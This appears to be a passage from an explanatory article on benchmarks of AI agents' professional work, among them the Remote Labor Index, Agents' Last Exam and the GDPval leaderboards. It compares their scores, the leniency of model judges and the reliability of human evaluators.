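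The most recent rankings compare models with each other and don't involve professionals. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* uses Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, ahead of Muse Wonder Full (1857) and Kimi K3.1 Pro (1856). On the usual Elo scale, a nine-point lead means winning about 51% of the time. The scale is fixed by setting another model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1600. These ratings can help someone choose between models, but they don't show how any model compares with a professional.

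### Would a client accept it?

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, comes closer to testing whether a client would accept the work. It has 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost \$200. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, evaluators compare the agent's files with the professional's and decide whether the agent met the brief at least as well, so that a "reasonable client" would accept the work. Three people judge each project and the majority decides. The *automation rate* is the share of projects that pass.

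At launch, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, and in October Scale Labs listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.25%, GPT-6 Astra at 20.83% and Fable 5.1 at 17.92%. The top two scores differ by one project, 51 versus 50 out of 240.

Part of the increase comes from larger budgets and the addition of a second agent, not from better models. The first agents could spend up to \$30 per project. For the July results, the limit was \$50 for most models and \$150 for Fable 5, and the second agent criticized successive drafts until it accepted one or the budget ran out. The new setup is a fair way to measure what agents can do now, but the change makes the trend harder to interpret.

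To pass, work must be acceptable to the client and at least as good as the professional's. A client might accept a logo that is slightly worse than the professional's, so if evaluators apply the second standard literally, the automation rate understates how much of the work clients would accept.

This may explain part of the difference from GDPval, where an older model did much better. RLI's evaluators also know which file is the professional's, while GDPval's experts don't, and some may judge the agent more harshly as a result. The kind of work probably matters more, because a language model is trained on far more reports and spreadsheets than 3D models and animated advertisements.

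Replacing the human evaluators with a model would make the test much cheaper, but the scores would be wrong. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a judge that opens the files in real applications and inspects them as a client would. The researchers set its threshold so that its average acceptance rate on four earlier models matched the human one. On newer models, it was much too generous:

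| Model | Human evaluators | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

One architecture project asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, but it used an image generator instead of rendering the picture from its 3D model, which was crude and malformed. To notice this, the judge has to inspect the geometry in the 3D file, and agents are still poor at operating that kind of software. As agents get better at making work look finished, a judge calibrated on earlier, less capable agents may accept more flawed work.

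The judge still put the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90. A developer could use it to choose which version of an agent to send to human evaluators, but not to estimate how many projects clients would accept.

### Harder tasks, lower scores

Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) tried to keep the realism of professional projects without the cost of human graders. Their benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, has 1,490 tasks, 150 of them public, from 55 fields. Experts contributed projects they had already completed, often over days or weeks. Programs grade most of the results. Tasks typically have at least one mandatory criterion, such as that a cutting tool doesn't collide with anything.

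The public tasks fall into three tiers. Here are the results for two of the strongest agents in the paper:

| Tier | Tasks | Codex with GPT-5.5: full passes | Codex with GPT-5.5: average score | Claude Code with Fable 5: full passes | Claude Code with Fable 5: average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term | 67 | 38.1% | 64.7% | 34.3% | 63.4% |
| Full-Spectrum | 55 | 22.7% | 36.0% | 20.9% | 34.1% |
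| Last-Exam | 38 | 0% | 11.2% | 0% | 5.2% |

Some tasks belong to more than one tier. Counting each task once, Codex fully passed 24.0% and Claude Code 22.0%. A few other agents each passed one of the 38 tasks in the hardest tier (2.6%). The zero scores in that tier are partly due to its design, because Sun and colleagues reserved it for workflows that nearly every agent fails.

The comparison with Terminal-Bench is more informative. Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 82% on that benchmark, which has about 100 tasks for agents that work through a terminal. The same model in the same harness fully passed 23.3% of 105 tasks from Agents' Last Exam that such agents can attempt. The two sets are similar in size, so the difference must come mainly from what the tasks require and how strictly the graders mark them.

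Sun and colleagues found that about three-quarters of the failures by Claude Code with Opus 4.7 came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. Agents often improvised a script where a professional would have used specialized software. Terminal-Bench tests knowledge of computing, which models have plenty of. A task in manufacturing or film editing also tests whether the agent knows how professionals in that field work.

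The contrast is even larger on Scale Labs' own leaderboards. Fable 5.1 solves 99.1% of the tasks in the second version of SWE-Bench Pro and 17.9% of the Remote Labor Index projects. Neither number estimates the share of professional work the model can do, because the first comes from well-described programming tasks with automatic tests and the second from freelance projects that include a lot of visual design. A benchmark with half its tasks from each would give a score near 58%, which wouldn't estimate that share any better.

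Researchers also disagree about which tasks a benchmark should include. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticize GDPval and Agents' Last Exam for choosing fields by their share of the economy or from an official list of occupations. They argue that AI's impact is concentrated in a few areas and that many tasks can't justify the price of the best models. Their own benchmark leaves out government and real estate and covers fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading. That selection makes sense for tracking the most advanced models, but someone who wants to know how many kinds of office work agents could take over needs a broader sample.

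### How good are the human yardsticks?

These studies use human judgment as the standard, but the judgment comes from only a few people. METR's study had only one maintainer from Sphinx and one from pytest. Epoch AI's test reflects one small institute's taste in charts and research plans. Another employer might accept the work that Epoch sent back, or reject the chart that Epoch now automates.

Reviewers also disagree. The maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about a third of the changes that their projects had accepted. The Remote Labor Index reports 94.4% agreement between evaluators, but two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.5% of projects, the best agent's rate at launch, would agree 95% of the time by chance. Agents now pass about a fifth of the projects, so measuring agreement again would be more informative.

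Finally, the tasks leave out much of what makes work difficult or easy. GDPval describes its tasks fully, so the agent doesn't have to find out what the client wants. *DAYJOB* instead gives one-line requests and folders of contradictory files. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that need direct contact with the client, so a freelancer's skill in asking the right questions doesn't count. An agent also can't show a client a draft and correct it. Not having to question the client helps agents, but not being able to revise after feedback probably hurts them, so it is hard to say whether scores would rise or fall in a real job.

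Revision takes time, because somebody has to find the faults first. In early 2025, METR found that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI, although the best models of the time could resolve 40% to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. The gap between passing tests and satisfying maintainers makes that result a little less surprising. METR suggests measuring how long agents and people take to reach a finished change, including review and revision. A company deciding whether to use an agent would find that more useful than knowing how many first drafts its reviewers would accept.
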